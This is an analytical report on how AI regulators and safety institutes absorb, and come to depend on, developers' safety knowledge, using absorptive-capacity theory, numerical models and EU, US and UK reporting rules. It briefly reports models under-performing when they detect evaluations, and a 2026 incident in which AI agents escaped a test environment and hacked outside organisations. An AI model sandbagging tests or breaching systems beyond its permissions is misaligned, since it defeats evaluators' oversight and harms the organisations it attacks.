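# Regulator absorptive capacity and dependence on AI developers for safety knowledge

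## Who produces AI safety knowledge and who has to judge it

Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. Researchers first used the term about companies, but it applies equally to the public bodies that oversee artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of companies, known as developers or labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and produce most of the detailed knowledge of how those models behave. Governments in Britain, the United States and the European Union have to judge whether the models are dangerous, but they rely on the same companies for much of what they know. Officials may learn a great deal this way and still never acquire the means to tell when a company is wrong.

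### What developers know, and why others do not

Most knowledge about a model's risks comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The simplest kind is a set of questions with known answers. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to draw out harmful behaviour. Uplift studies compare how well people manage a task with and without the model's help. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments for companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI), lists all three among its examples of evaluations.

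The quality of an evaluation depends on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and computing that testers use to get a model to show its full ability. A low score can result from a weak model or from weak elicitation, and testers can't tell which from the score alone. A model may also score low because it detects the evaluation and under-performs, which the code includes in its definition of deception.

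Developers report their results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the card. An outside body needs permission, called pre-deployment access, to test the model before its public release.

Developers are better placed than anyone outside to study their models. They hold the weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and they know what data and methods went into training. They can read the chain of thought, the working that some models write out before answering, even where customers cannot. They have versions of the model without the usual safeguards, and they use new models internally before anyone else sees them. They also have logs of how customers use the product and the computing power to repeat large tests many times. They pay experienced researchers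 far more than a civil service scale allows.

Money would close some of these gaps, because a government can buy computing time and, if its pay rules allow, hire researchers. But it can get model weights and usage logs only if the developer consents or a law compels disclosure.

### Regulators and institutes

Two kinds of public body judge AI safety knowledge. Regulators have legal power to set or enforce duties on developers. AI safety institutes test and study advanced AI, usually without enforcement power.

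The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department's standards agency, are safety institutes. These three bodies have the longest record of dealing with developers, and most of the evidence on AI is about them. More recently, California and New York have assigned state offices to receive developers' reports.

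Regulators and institutes are vulnerable to developers in different ways. A regulator can require a developer to answer its questions, but it has to defend how it uses the answers, possibly in court against that developer. An institute has no decisions to defend, but it has to stay on good enough terms with developers to keep its access.

### Documents, access and people

Developers' knowledge reaches governments through three channels.

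Documents are the easiest evidence for regulators to obtain. System cards are public, and some public bodies also receive fuller versions in confidence. A company that has signed the European code gives the AI Office a Model Report, in which it justifies its view that the risks are acceptable and describes how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how it elicited the model's capabilities. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each of these evaluations, and the Office can ask for more. Officials can use the samples to check the company's summary against a small part of the underlying evidence, but only if they know how to read raw transcripts.

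Access to a model lets a public body produce its own knowledge. Testers may get the same interface as a paying customer, a version with fewer safeguards, or the chain of thought as well. The European code commits its signatories to give independent outside evaluators, who need not work for a government, free access to their most capable released models, the chains of thought where these exist, and the versions with the fewest safety measures. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer still has a large say in which version outsiders see and for how long.

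Some safety knowledge is never written down, such as which test results an experienced researcher would disbelieve, and it reaches regulators through people. Some leave a company for a government job, while others come as secondees, lent for a fixed time and expecting to return. A few report on their employers. The AI Office has opened a secure tool through which people working with AI providers can report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

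### Duties to report as of December 2026

In the European Union, the AI Act's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and make it available to the authorities. Under *Article 55*, providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU's Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the negotiations over the Omnibus, noted that the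 delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

The code of practice is one way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories give the Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. The Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it has an interim report and thinks the company is acting in good faith. Signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. A company that has not signed must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

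California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) puts its heavier duties on companies with revenues above $500 million. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, either separately or in a system card. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All developers above the law's computing threshold, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone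 faces imminent death or serious injury. The statute does not give the office access to the models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follows California closely on public reports and internal use, but cuts the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets that office consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must cover the office's running costs, so it will have money to hire its own staff.

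The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers who take part can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. The order covers only hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, rather than the testing centre, decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests. The section does not authorise mandatory licensing, so on paper a developer can decline to take part.

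Britain relies on voluntary agreements with AI developers. The AI Security Institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*). In December 2025 Google DeepMind added a memorandum with the institute on safety and security research, which the company announced in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). The institute says its work with developers aims both to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure (AI Security Institute, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

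### Using knowledge and depending on it

A public body depends on a developer if it could not reach or defend a judgement when the developer withheld, delayed or slanted its information. Using industry data does not by itself amount to dependence, since any public body that oversees a technical industry uses such data, and should.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, describes a case from the autumn of 2026 in which the Office sought information from both companies after AI agents hacked outside organisations. One OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for more.

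Somebody at the Office evidently had enough expertise to see that something was missing, but the Office responded by asking the same two companies again. Even its right to ask is in dispute, because lawyers contest whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Legal powers work well against a developer that withholds information, and deadlines backed by fines work fairly well against delay, but neither does much about slanted evidence. A company can answer every question fully and on time and still have chosen weak tests or done a poor job of eliciting its model's capabilities. To notice this, the public body needs staff who could have run the tests themselves, or results from another source for comparison.

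Whether reliance on developers weakens a public body depends on whether the body is compared with its earlier state or with what it could have become without them. For example, an institute with ten staff who have never tested a model for hacking ability might learn to do it well through two years of joint work with a developer. It would then be more capable than before. If it had instead spent the same time and salaries building its own tests, its staff might have ended up knowing less, but they might also have learned something the partnership never taught them, such as how to test a model whose maker refuses to cooperate. The partnership could therefore have left the institute without a useful skill, even though its staff learned from it.

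Comparing what a regulator knows now with what it knew in the past is easier but more likely to mislead, because models change so fast that a regulator can know more each year and still fall further behind. For budget decisions, the relevant comparison is with what the regulator would know if it had built expertise in-house, though nobody can observe this directly. That comparison doesn't apply to knowledge that requires model weights and usage logs, because these are not for sale and the regulator never had an in-house alternative. A regulator that started with no expertise can also depend completely on developers without their having weakened it.

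One of two rival predictions is that outside knowledge will replace the regulator's own expertise, an effect known as crowding out. A manager with a fixed budget and a competent report from the developer sees little reason to pay for a second set of tests. The manager moves testing posts elsewhere, and the remaining staff get less practice at testing and more at reading reports. After a few years they have trouble saying what a good report should contain, which makes the next one harder to question and makes it seem an even better substitute for their own work.

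The other prediction is that outside knowledge builds a regulator's expertise. Officials learn how to design evaluations by reading detailed ones, and they learn where a model fails through joint testing. A recruit from a developer can also train colleagues. As staff learn from outside knowledge, they become better able to use more of it, so the case for hiring more staff gets stronger as the supply grows.

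The predictions differ in ways that an outsider can check. If outside knowledge crowds out a body's own expertise, its spending on in-house testers should stall or fall once developers' material starts to arrive, and its findings should rarely differ from the developers'. If outside knowledge builds expertise, the body should keep hiring, find problems that the developers missed, and be able to test a model without the developer's help. Both predictions could hold, for different bodies or for the same body at different times, depending on how much the staff knew when the material first arrived.

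## How prior knowledge limits what an organisation can learn

How much an organisation can learn from outsiders depends largely on what it already knows about the field. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) built a theory of companies on this idea in *Absorptive Capacity*. They defined absorptive capacity in three steps, recognising the value of outside knowledge, assimilating it and applying it, and limited the last step to commercial ends.

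Each of these steps can fail on its own. Suppose a system card reports a low score for a model's hacking ability, but the testers allowed only one attempt at each task. An official who notices this limit has recognised valuable information. Assimilating it means working out how much the score might rise with more attempts, and applying it might mean asking for a new test. If the official doesn't notice the limit, they have no reason to take the later steps, and the office may never find out that it missed anything.

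### Why learning is cumulative

Cohen and Levinthal started from the psychology of memory. People store new facts by linking them to concepts they already hold, so someone who knows more concepts in a field learns more from the same text. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed.

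Brief exposure to a subject does little good. Cohen and Levinthal drew on the psychologist Harry Harlow, who concluded that learners carry little over from one type of problem to the next if they stop practising the first before they have mastered it. By the same logic, an official who takes a two-day course on evaluations may learn the vocabulary of a system card but still be unable to criticise the tests it describes.

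Expertise therefore grows in small steps, and fastest in areas close to what a person already knows. Someone who has run clinical trials could probably follow an uplift study without much help, since the two have similar designs, but might understand nothing in a log of a model attacking a computer network. When nobody can predict where useful information will come from, a varied background helps because some of the new material is more likely to relate to something familiar.

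### From individual experts to a capable organisation

For an organisation to learn well, what its staff learn has to reach the colleagues who can use it, so hiring clever people is not enough. Many organisations rely on gatekeepers, staff who follow outside knowledge and explain it to their colleagues. Gatekeepers are most useful when outside experts and the rest of the staff share little knowledge, as is the case in most government offices that deal with AI developers.

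Relying on a single gatekeeper works badly when technology changes fast and unpredictably, because nobody can know in advance which part of the organisation will need a given piece of information. For example, if researchers found a new way for models to detect that they are being tested, the finding would affect the design of the agency's own evaluations, the wording of its information requests and perhaps an investigation already under way. The gatekeeper would have to see all of these connections. In such conditions, Cohen and Levinthal advise exposing a fairly broad range of staff directly to the outside world.

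Even an excellent gatekeeper can only pass on what colleagues can understand. If the lawyers and managers who receive a briefing do not know what elicitation is, a warning about weak elicitation will sound like a technical quibble. The whole group needs some background knowledge, and it needs more when the subject is more specialised.

People who all know the same things communicate easily but may struggle to take in knowledge from elsewhere, and in the extreme case they reject ideas because outsiders thought of them. Cohen and Levinthal therefore recommended partial overlap, with enough common knowledge for staff to understand each other and enough variety for the group to connect with many outside sources. They pointed to Japanese companies that moved research staff into marketing or manufacturing, often for several years, which gave them common ground with other departments and broadened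 what they knew. An AI regulator might do the same by having its lawyers work with the testing team for a year. It also helps if staff know who, inside or outside the organisation, understands a problem that they do not.

An organisation that lacks expertise can recruit specialists or hire consultants. Cohen and Levinthal thought this had limited effect where the new knowledge has to be integrated with the organisation's other work. Much of an expert's usefulness depends on unwritten knowledge of the employer, such as how decisions get made and which problems matter most, and people learn this only by working there. They cite research that found considerable delays before new technical staff became integrated. A researcher who moves from a developer to a regulator knows how to test a model but still has to learn what the statute allows, what standard of proof a court will expect and whom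 to persuade. The regulator also needs technically competent existing staff who can use the newcomer's knowledge. Consultants face the same obstacles and usually leave sooner.

Organisations that join partnerships still need in-house expertise. Cohen and Levinthal warned that firms joining a cooperative research venture in a fast-moving field should expect to spend more than their direct contribution, because they also have to invest internally before they can use what the venture produces. Similarly, a safety institute that tests models jointly with a developer needs staff time to study the results afterwards and repeat some of the work alone.

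### Lockout

A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new knowledge from it, however valuable that knowledge becomes. Cohen and Levinthal called this lockout and gave two causes. First, managers without expertise do not see the significance of developments that should change their minds, so they keep their low opinion of the field. Second, catching up becomes more expensive, because newer knowledge builds on older knowledge and a latecomer has to acquire both. Managers who eventually notice what they have missed may then rationally decide that catching up is not worth the money.

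In *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm*, Cohen and Levinthal argued that absorptive capacity helps a firm exploit technological advances and also lets it predict their nature more accurately. A regulator that foresees a dangerous ability can have a test ready when models acquire it, instead of starting to design one afterwards.

An organisation's knowledge also affects its ambitions. Firms with plenty of expertise pursue the opportunities they see, while firms with little tend to wait until profits or market share fall and then look for a remedy. Both habits reinforce themselves. A firm that does little research, for example, notices few opportunities and so sees little reason to do more. A regulator that waited for problems in this way would build up its testing team after each serious incident and neglect it in between.

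Firms acquire absorptive capacity most easily as a by-product of routine work, when the outside knowledge is closely related to that work. To absorb less related knowledge, they have to dedicate staff to learning it, and they may not even think to do so. This should worry a regulator whose routine work is reading documents, because its staff will not learn to run evaluations unless somebody decides that they should and pays for it.

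The lockout argument applies less strongly to governments than to firms. According to the theory, catching up is expensive, and a firm will not spend more on it than it expects to earn back. A government can decide that public safety justifies the expense, but only if someone in it understands what the money would buy.

### The model and a regulator's example

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had already put the core of the theory into an equation:

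z = M + γ(θS + T)

Here z is the firm's addition to its stock of useful technical knowledge, M is its own research, and S is its rivals' research. θ is the share of S that leaks out, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities. Absorptive capacity, γ, is a fraction between zero and one that rises with M. A firm's own research therefore both produces new knowledge and lets the firm use knowledge from others. If M is zero, γ may be close to zero too, and the firm can then use little outside knowledge, however much is available.

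Leaked knowledge has a particular meaning in the model. Wiethaus (2005), in *Business Strategies Towards the Creation, Absorption and Dissemination of New Technologies*, quotes the 1989 definition, which covers valuable research knowledge that becomes publicly accessible. A regulator also receives confidential material, so a version for regulators can replace the whole bracket with K, the knowledge that developers supply by any route:

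z = M + γK, with γ = M/(M + 20)

The formula for γ is one simple way to make capacity rise with the regulator's own work, quickly at first and then more slowly. The 20 is the amount of its own work at which the regulator can use half of what it receives. The numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured any of them for a real agency.

| Developers' knowledge (K) | Regulator's own work (M) | Share it can use (γ) | Useful knowledge (z) |
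|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 70 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.2 | 45 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.5 | 120 |

Raising the regulator's own work from 5 units to 20 adds 45 units of useful knowledge when developers supply 100 units, and 75 when they supply 200. In-house staff therefore add more when more outside knowledge is available, which supports the prediction that developers' knowledge builds a regulator's expertise. For a regulator that starts with 5 units of its own work and 100 from developers, demanding twice as much disclosure adds only 20 units, less than half of the 45 it would gain by hiring enough testers to raise its own work to 20.

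The constant has to stay at 20, even for harder fields. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that in harder fields each extra unit of an organisation's own research adds more to its capacity. When M is smaller than the constant, raising the constant in the simple formula makes each extra unit add less, which contradicts that assumption.

Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, objected that the 1989 assumption makes the return on in-house research rise without limit as the subject gets harder, even when absorption becomes almost impossible. In their more general model, the return rises with difficulty at first and later falls. The dispute matters to a small agency facing a very hard subject, because difficulty is always a reason to do more in-house work under the 1989 assumption but can become a reason to give up under Leahy and Neary's.

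The example also leaves out lockout. Its first unit of own work is the most valuable, so an agency with no expertise would have the strongest incentive to start. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, caution that where absorptive capacity is very low, more outside knowledge may not increase the incentive to build it. An S-shaped curve, on which the first few hires achieve little, is closer to that situation. With γ = M²/(M² + 400) and K at 100, the first 5 units of own work yield about 11 units of useful knowledge, or roughly 2 each, and the next 15 yield about 59, or roughly 4 each. An agency that hired two specialists, saw little benefit and stopped would be right about the benefit so far but would miss the larger gains from further hiring.

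Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, used the same kind of formula as the regulator's example and suggested that an S-shaped curve might be more realistic. His main finding, contrary to Cohen and Levinthal, is that absorptive capacity raises research spending only if the market is small or the learning effect is weak. When a firm gets better at learning from its rivals, they have less reason to do research that it can copy, which leaves it less to learn. Regulators do not compete with developers for customers, so the result does not transfer directly. But K could still shrink as M grows, if a developer volunteers less information to an agency that has become good at finding fault. Unlike voluntary agreements, legal duties to disclose would limit that response.

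### What the company data show

Nobody can observe absorptive capacity directly, so Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory by looking at firms' research spending. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more where outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb. They treated basic science as harder to absorb than applied science because its findings are less tailored to a firm's needs.

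They combined American government data on research spending from 1975 to 1977 with a survey in which research managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant various scientific fields were to progress in their industry. The sample covered 1,719 business units belonging to 318 firms in 151 lines of business. Their preferred estimate corrected for uneven variation in the data and used the 1,302 units that did research. In that estimate, research spending as a percentage of sales was 0.189 percentage points higher for each additional point of relevance given to a basic science field, and 0.080 points lower for each additional point given to an applied one. The difference between the basic and applied coefficients was statistically significant under all three of their estimation methods.

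Computer science did not fit the pattern, because it was classed as an applied field but its coefficient resembled those of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that the field advanced so quickly that firms needed to do more research of their own to keep up. If they were right, anyone who wants to understand AI should need to do at least as much in-house work.

The association with research spending also varied by the source of the knowledge. It was strongest for universities, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, though not every step in this ranking was statistically significant. The order matched the prediction that a firm needs less research of its own to use knowledge already tailored to its needs. A firm can welcome that saving, because an equipment supplier wants its customer to succeed with the equipment. A regulator has more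 reason for caution when a developer tailors evidence for it, because the developer also wants a favourable decision.

Cohen and Levinthal also found that firms in chemicals and electrical equipment spent more on research where more knowledge leaked between competitors, although under one method the result just missed statistical significance. Economists had usually assumed that such leaks discourage research. This finding is the closest the study comes to showing that outside knowledge encourages in-house investment.

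The results explain what firms spent but don't measure what they learned. Industries close to basic science might also spend more for another reason, such as larger rewards for a discovery. The two main coefficients exclude business units that did no research, which are the units most like an agency with no testers. Cohen and Levinthal acknowledged that a firm may need some initial capacity before the learning environment affects its spending.

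Later studies filled part of the gap, though all of their evidence comes from businesses. Leahy and Neary list supporting evidence from industries in thirteen OECD countries and from a case study of pharmaceutical companies. They also cite a finding that local firms gain most from the presence of foreign-owned firms when the two are technologically closest. That finding is discouraging for public bodies, most of which are far behind the developers they want to learn from.

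### Revisions and loose measurement

Lane and Lubatkin (1998) later revised the theory, arguing that absorptive capacity belongs to a pair of organisations, a "student" and a "teacher". How much the student learns depends on how similar the two are in their basic knowledge, internal organisation and the problems they usually work on. An agency might therefore learn easily from a foreign safety institute but with great difficulty from a developer, even if the developer knows more. It might also learn more from one developer than from another, and end up judging the whole industry by the company it understands best.

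Zahra and George (2002) separated potential capacity, the ability to acquire and assimilate knowledge, from realised capacity, the ability to transform and exploit it. The distinction is useful when a government divides these tasks between institutions. A safety institute can become expert in testing models while the departments with power over developers carry on as before. The government then has high potential capacity but little realised capacity.

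Todorova and Durisin (2007) objected that this version had dropped the recognition of value, which Cohen and Levinthal put first, and they restored it. They also argued that an organisation sometimes has to change its way of thinking before it can take in new knowledge. For instance, an agency used to products that behave the same way every time would have to rethink what a safety test proves before it could make sense of a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Todorova and Durisin also argued that powerful people inside and outside an organisation influence which knowledge it takes up. An agency could adopt a developer's view of a risk because the developer has good access to ministers, rather than because of the evidence.

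Research on absorptive capacity has grown much faster than agreement about what it has established. Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity*, noted that researchers study only some of the supposed causes of absorptive capacity, and that the available data strongly influence which ones they choose. Two studies can therefore use the same term for different things. Within twenty years, more than 10,000 publications had cited the concept, yet according to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* the organisational routines behind it remained, with very few exceptions, a "black box". *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, a review of the field, found that researchers had concentrated on tangible outcomes and neglected organisational design and the role of individuals.

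Research spending is an obvious but poor measure of absorptive capacity. Capacity accumulates over years, so one year's budget is little guide to how much expertise an organisation has, and money spent on the wrong skills adds little capacity. Counting an AI agency's technical staff has the same weakness. A better test would be to give the staff a system card with known flaws and count how many they find.

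### Public bodies without a profit signal

A company that fails to absorb important knowledge eventually loses sales to a competitor that has absorbed it, and the loss is hard to ignore even if it comes late. A regulator that fails to understand a risk may see no consequence for years, and if no accident happens, it cannot easily tell whether it judged well or was lucky. Harvey and colleagues (2010) examined how to apply absorptive capacity theory where there is no market, and Butler and Ferlie (2020) used British evidence to develop the theory for public service organisations.

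A firm gains from every additional unit of useful knowledge, so it responds to a larger supply by investing more. Without that signal, a public body may aim only to know enough. Suppose that, in the numerical example, it considers 70 units sufficient. It then needs 20 units of its own work when developers supply 100 units, but only about 9 when they supply 200. A finance ministry looking for savings would see room to cut the body's own work, and this is how a larger supply from developers can lead to crowding out.

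Public bodies also use knowledge in ways companies rarely do. A George Washington University study, *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), compared how American regulators keep up with gene therapies and with connected and autonomous vehicles. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles gene therapies under its existing procedure for experimental drugs. The work is difficult because a treatment's benefit may fade and harm may appear only years later, but a single agency is in charge and companies must satisfy it before they begin trials. Responsibility for vehicles is split among federal, state and local bodies, and the older rules covered drivers and cars separately, which makes little sense when the car drives itself.

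The study found that regulators used several strategies to obtain expertise, some of which companies also use. Unlike companies, the regulators treated absorptive capacity as a public good. In two of the strategies, which the study calls "convening" and "seeding", an agency spends its own resources to help outsiders assimilate, translate and exploit new knowledge. A company would hesitate to do this because its competitors would benefit, but a regulator has no competitors and gains if universities, standards bodies and smaller firms understand the technology better.

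The comparison suggests that public bodies can expand their technical competence while a technology is changing quickly. However, it rests on two American cases, and the FDA has decades of experience with drugs and a power to refuse approval that AI safety institutes lack. AI oversight looks more like the vehicle case because it is spread over several bodies with different powers. An AI agency could still do something like convening and seeding by publishing its testing tools or paying university groups to repeat developers' evaluations. It could then check doubtful results with outside experts, as long as those experts did not themselves rely on the developers for funding and access.

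## When outside knowledge replaces an agency's own expertise

Cohen and Levinthal expected outside knowledge to encourage in-house research, but they were describing firms that invest for profit and learn mostly from sources that aren't seeking their approval, such as universities and rivals' leaked research. An agency regulating AI has no profits to guide its budget, and it learns from developers who want a favourable decision. Either difference can cause outside knowledge to discourage in-house research instead.

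### Budgets that stop at a target

An agency that aims only to know enough needs less in-house work when developers supply more knowledge, which can leave it worse off later. In the regulator's formula, z = M + KM/(M + 20), z is the agency's useful knowledge, M is its own work, and K is the knowledge developers supply. Suppose a finance ministry stops funding the agency once z reaches 45 units. When developers supply 100 units, the condition reduces to M² + 75M − 900 = 0, and the agency needs about 10.5 units of its own work. When they supply 200, it becomes M² + 175M − 900 = 0, and the agency needs only 5.

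The agency's in-house work has halved, but it still reaches its target, so an outsider sees no change. The loss becomes visible if the developers go back to supplying 100 units. The smaller agency then falls to 25 units of useful knowledge, whereas an agency that had kept its staff would return to about 45. Rehiring takes time, and in a fast-moving field the agency also risks lockout.

A ministry could instead leave staffing alone, or pay for more work as long as each extra unit adds enough knowledge. An extra unit of work adds 1 + 20K/(M + 20)² units of knowledge, which is about 3.1 for the original agency. The last row of the table assumes that the ministry keeps hiring until this figure falls back to 3.1.

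| Funding rule | Own work after supply doubles | Useful knowledge | Useful knowledge if supply then halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund to a target of 45 | 5 | 45 | 25 |
| Keep staffing constant | 10.5 | 79 | 45 |
| Fund while an extra unit adds at least 3.1 | 23 | 130 | 77 |

All three agencies start with 10.5 units of work and learn in the same way, so their results differ only because of the funding rule. Cohen and Levinthal's mechanism still operates in the first row. After the cuts, one more unit of work would add about 7.4 units of knowledge, so the ministry has removed testing posts just when they became more valuable.

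Whenever in-house work and outside supply both add to useful knowledge, an agency with a fixed target needs less of one when it gets more of the other, so the direction of the result does not depend on this particular formula. With the S-shaped curve, where the first few hires achieve little, in-house work falls from about 13.5 units to 9.3 when supply doubles, and useful knowledge drops to 27 if supply then halves.

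Such a cut can be sensible. The ministry might spend the savings on testers for a risk that developers neglect, and the public gains if the developers' supply of knowledge is secure. But the ministry then relies on the developers' continued cooperation. This reliance is safer where a law requires disclosure, as in the European Union, than under a voluntary agreement that a company can leave.

The bet is hard to assess because nobody can measure z. A ministry can count the system cards an agency has reviewed and the deadlines it has met, but both figures can hold steady while the agency's testers leave. Companies have a milder form of this problem. Cohen and Levinthal had little confidence that firms invest the right amount in absorptive capacity, because it is intangible and its benefits are indirect. They thought a firm may be unwilling to give up current output to let its technical staff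 broaden their knowledge.

They also compared lockout with what the organisation theorists Levitt and March called a competency trap, in which an organisation does well with an inferior method, so it keeps using it and never gets enough experience with a better one to make the switch worthwhile. An agency could fall into this trap by becoming very efficient at reviewing developers' reports. Its own tests would then look slow and clumsy, and each year managers would have a slightly better case for doing fewer of them.

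Outside knowledge that is easy to read can also make in-house expertise seem unnecessary. In Cohen and Levinthal's extreme case, anyone can assimilate outside knowledge without special training, and a firm's own research has no effect on its absorptive capacity. A well-written risk summary comes close to this. An official with no technical background can understand its conclusion that a model is safe and repeat it accurately to a minister. Checking the conclusion still takes just as much expertise, and the official may not realise that the agency hasn't checked it.

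### Learning from a party that wants a particular answer

Cohen and Levinthal mentioned the danger of self-interested sources only in a footnote about why markets for information often fail. A buyer who lacks information cannot tell what it is worth, and a better-informed seller tries to exploit this. Developers rarely sell their safety knowledge to governments, but they have an interest in what governments conclude from it.

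A regulator can still learn a lot from an interested party if it knows what to infer from silence. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) analyse sellers who can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them. Suppose a test gives each AI model a danger score from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and every developer knows its own score. If all the developers stayed silent, the regulator would assume the average, 3, so developers with a 1 or a 2 would rather publish. The unpublished scores then average 4, so a developer with a 3 publishes too. That raises the average to 4.5, and a developer with a 4 publishes. The regulator can then conclude that any developer still silent has a 5.

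The argument fails if the regulator does not know whether the developer has a score. Suppose half the developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't, and their models are no more dangerous than average. Developers whose models score 1, 2 or 3 still publish, but those whose models score 4 or 5 can stay silent, because the regulator cannot tell them apart from developers that have no score. The regulator's best estimate for a model with no published score is about 3.4, so it treats the most dangerous models as only slightly worse than average. A regulator that has never heard of the test does not notice that scores are missing.

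An agency's own expertise affects how much a developer can leave out without being questioned. Staff who have run hacking evaluations know which results a competent developer would have, and they ask about any that are missing.

Disclosure laws close only part of this gap. Milgrom and Grossman assumed that the seller knows the truth about its product, but a developer can avoid finding out by skipping a test or running a weak one. A duty to report every result may even give it a reason not to test.

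Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), explained how a party with better information can end up making decisions that legally belong to someone else. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the superior succeeds, she chooses the project she prefers. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal, as long as their interests overlap enough to make that better than doing nothing.

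A subordinate in effect decides when it is informed and its superior is not. If the superior is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, this happens with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose an agency, as the superior, can form its own view in 60 percent of cases and a developer, as the subordinate, can do so in 90 percent. The developer then in effect decides 36 percent of the time. If staff cuts reduce the agency's figure to 30 percent, the developer's share rises to 63 percent, although the agency's legal powers have not changed.

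Aghion and Tirole's model probably understates the problem for AI. In their model, a superior who distrusts a proposal can reject it, and then nothing happens. But where a company can release an AI system unless an authority intervenes, the release goes ahead if the agency does nothing. An agency that suspects a problem but cannot identify it may therefore get the same outcome as one that trusts the developer completely.

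Aghion and Tirole also argued that a superior can gain by staying partly uninformed, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. By analogy, an agency that always redid developers' evaluations might discourage them from doing careful ones. I think this effect would be modest, because developers also study their models to satisfy customers and avoid lawsuits.

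*A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai, 2025) models a case in which an agency's policy preferences can lead an outside party to produce better information than political leaders could get from that party. A sceptical AI agency might similarly push a developer to bring stronger evidence than a friendly minister would receive. This works only if the agency can tell strong evidence from weak, so the agency would still need testers.

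### What happened to firms that bought in knowledge

The nearest systematic evidence comes from firms that buy research or technology from others, and it gives each prediction some support. *In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 2004) examines whether making knowledge and buying it are complements, meaning that adding one improves performance more in a firm that already does the other. The data come from a 1993 survey of Belgian manufacturers, in which 269 innovating firms gave complete answers. "Buying" includes licensing technology, contracting out research, taking over companies for their technology and hiring skilled staff.

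Firms that produced their own knowledge and also bought it from outside earned 20.5 percent of their 1992 sales from products introduced or substantially improved in the previous two years, about 7 percentage points more than other firms. After adjusting for size, industry, spending on innovation and other differences, Cassiman and Veugelers still found that the two activities were complements (p = 0.018).

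The result is less secure than that figure suggests. The test compares four groups of firms, and two of them, those that only bought research and those that neither did nor bought any, had about 16 firms each, or 6 percent of the sample. Firms that did neither also tended to do better than firms that did just one. This pattern favors a finding of complementarity, but it is hard to believe that doing no research and buying none improved their products. Cassiman and Veugelers acknowledged that their data could not prove complementarity.

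Veugelers found that buying knowledge stimulated firms' own research spending rather than crowding it out, at least in firms that already had a research department. If agencies behave the same way, outside knowledge should lead those with a testing team to hire more staff. The finding doesn't support the same expectation for agencies that start without a team.

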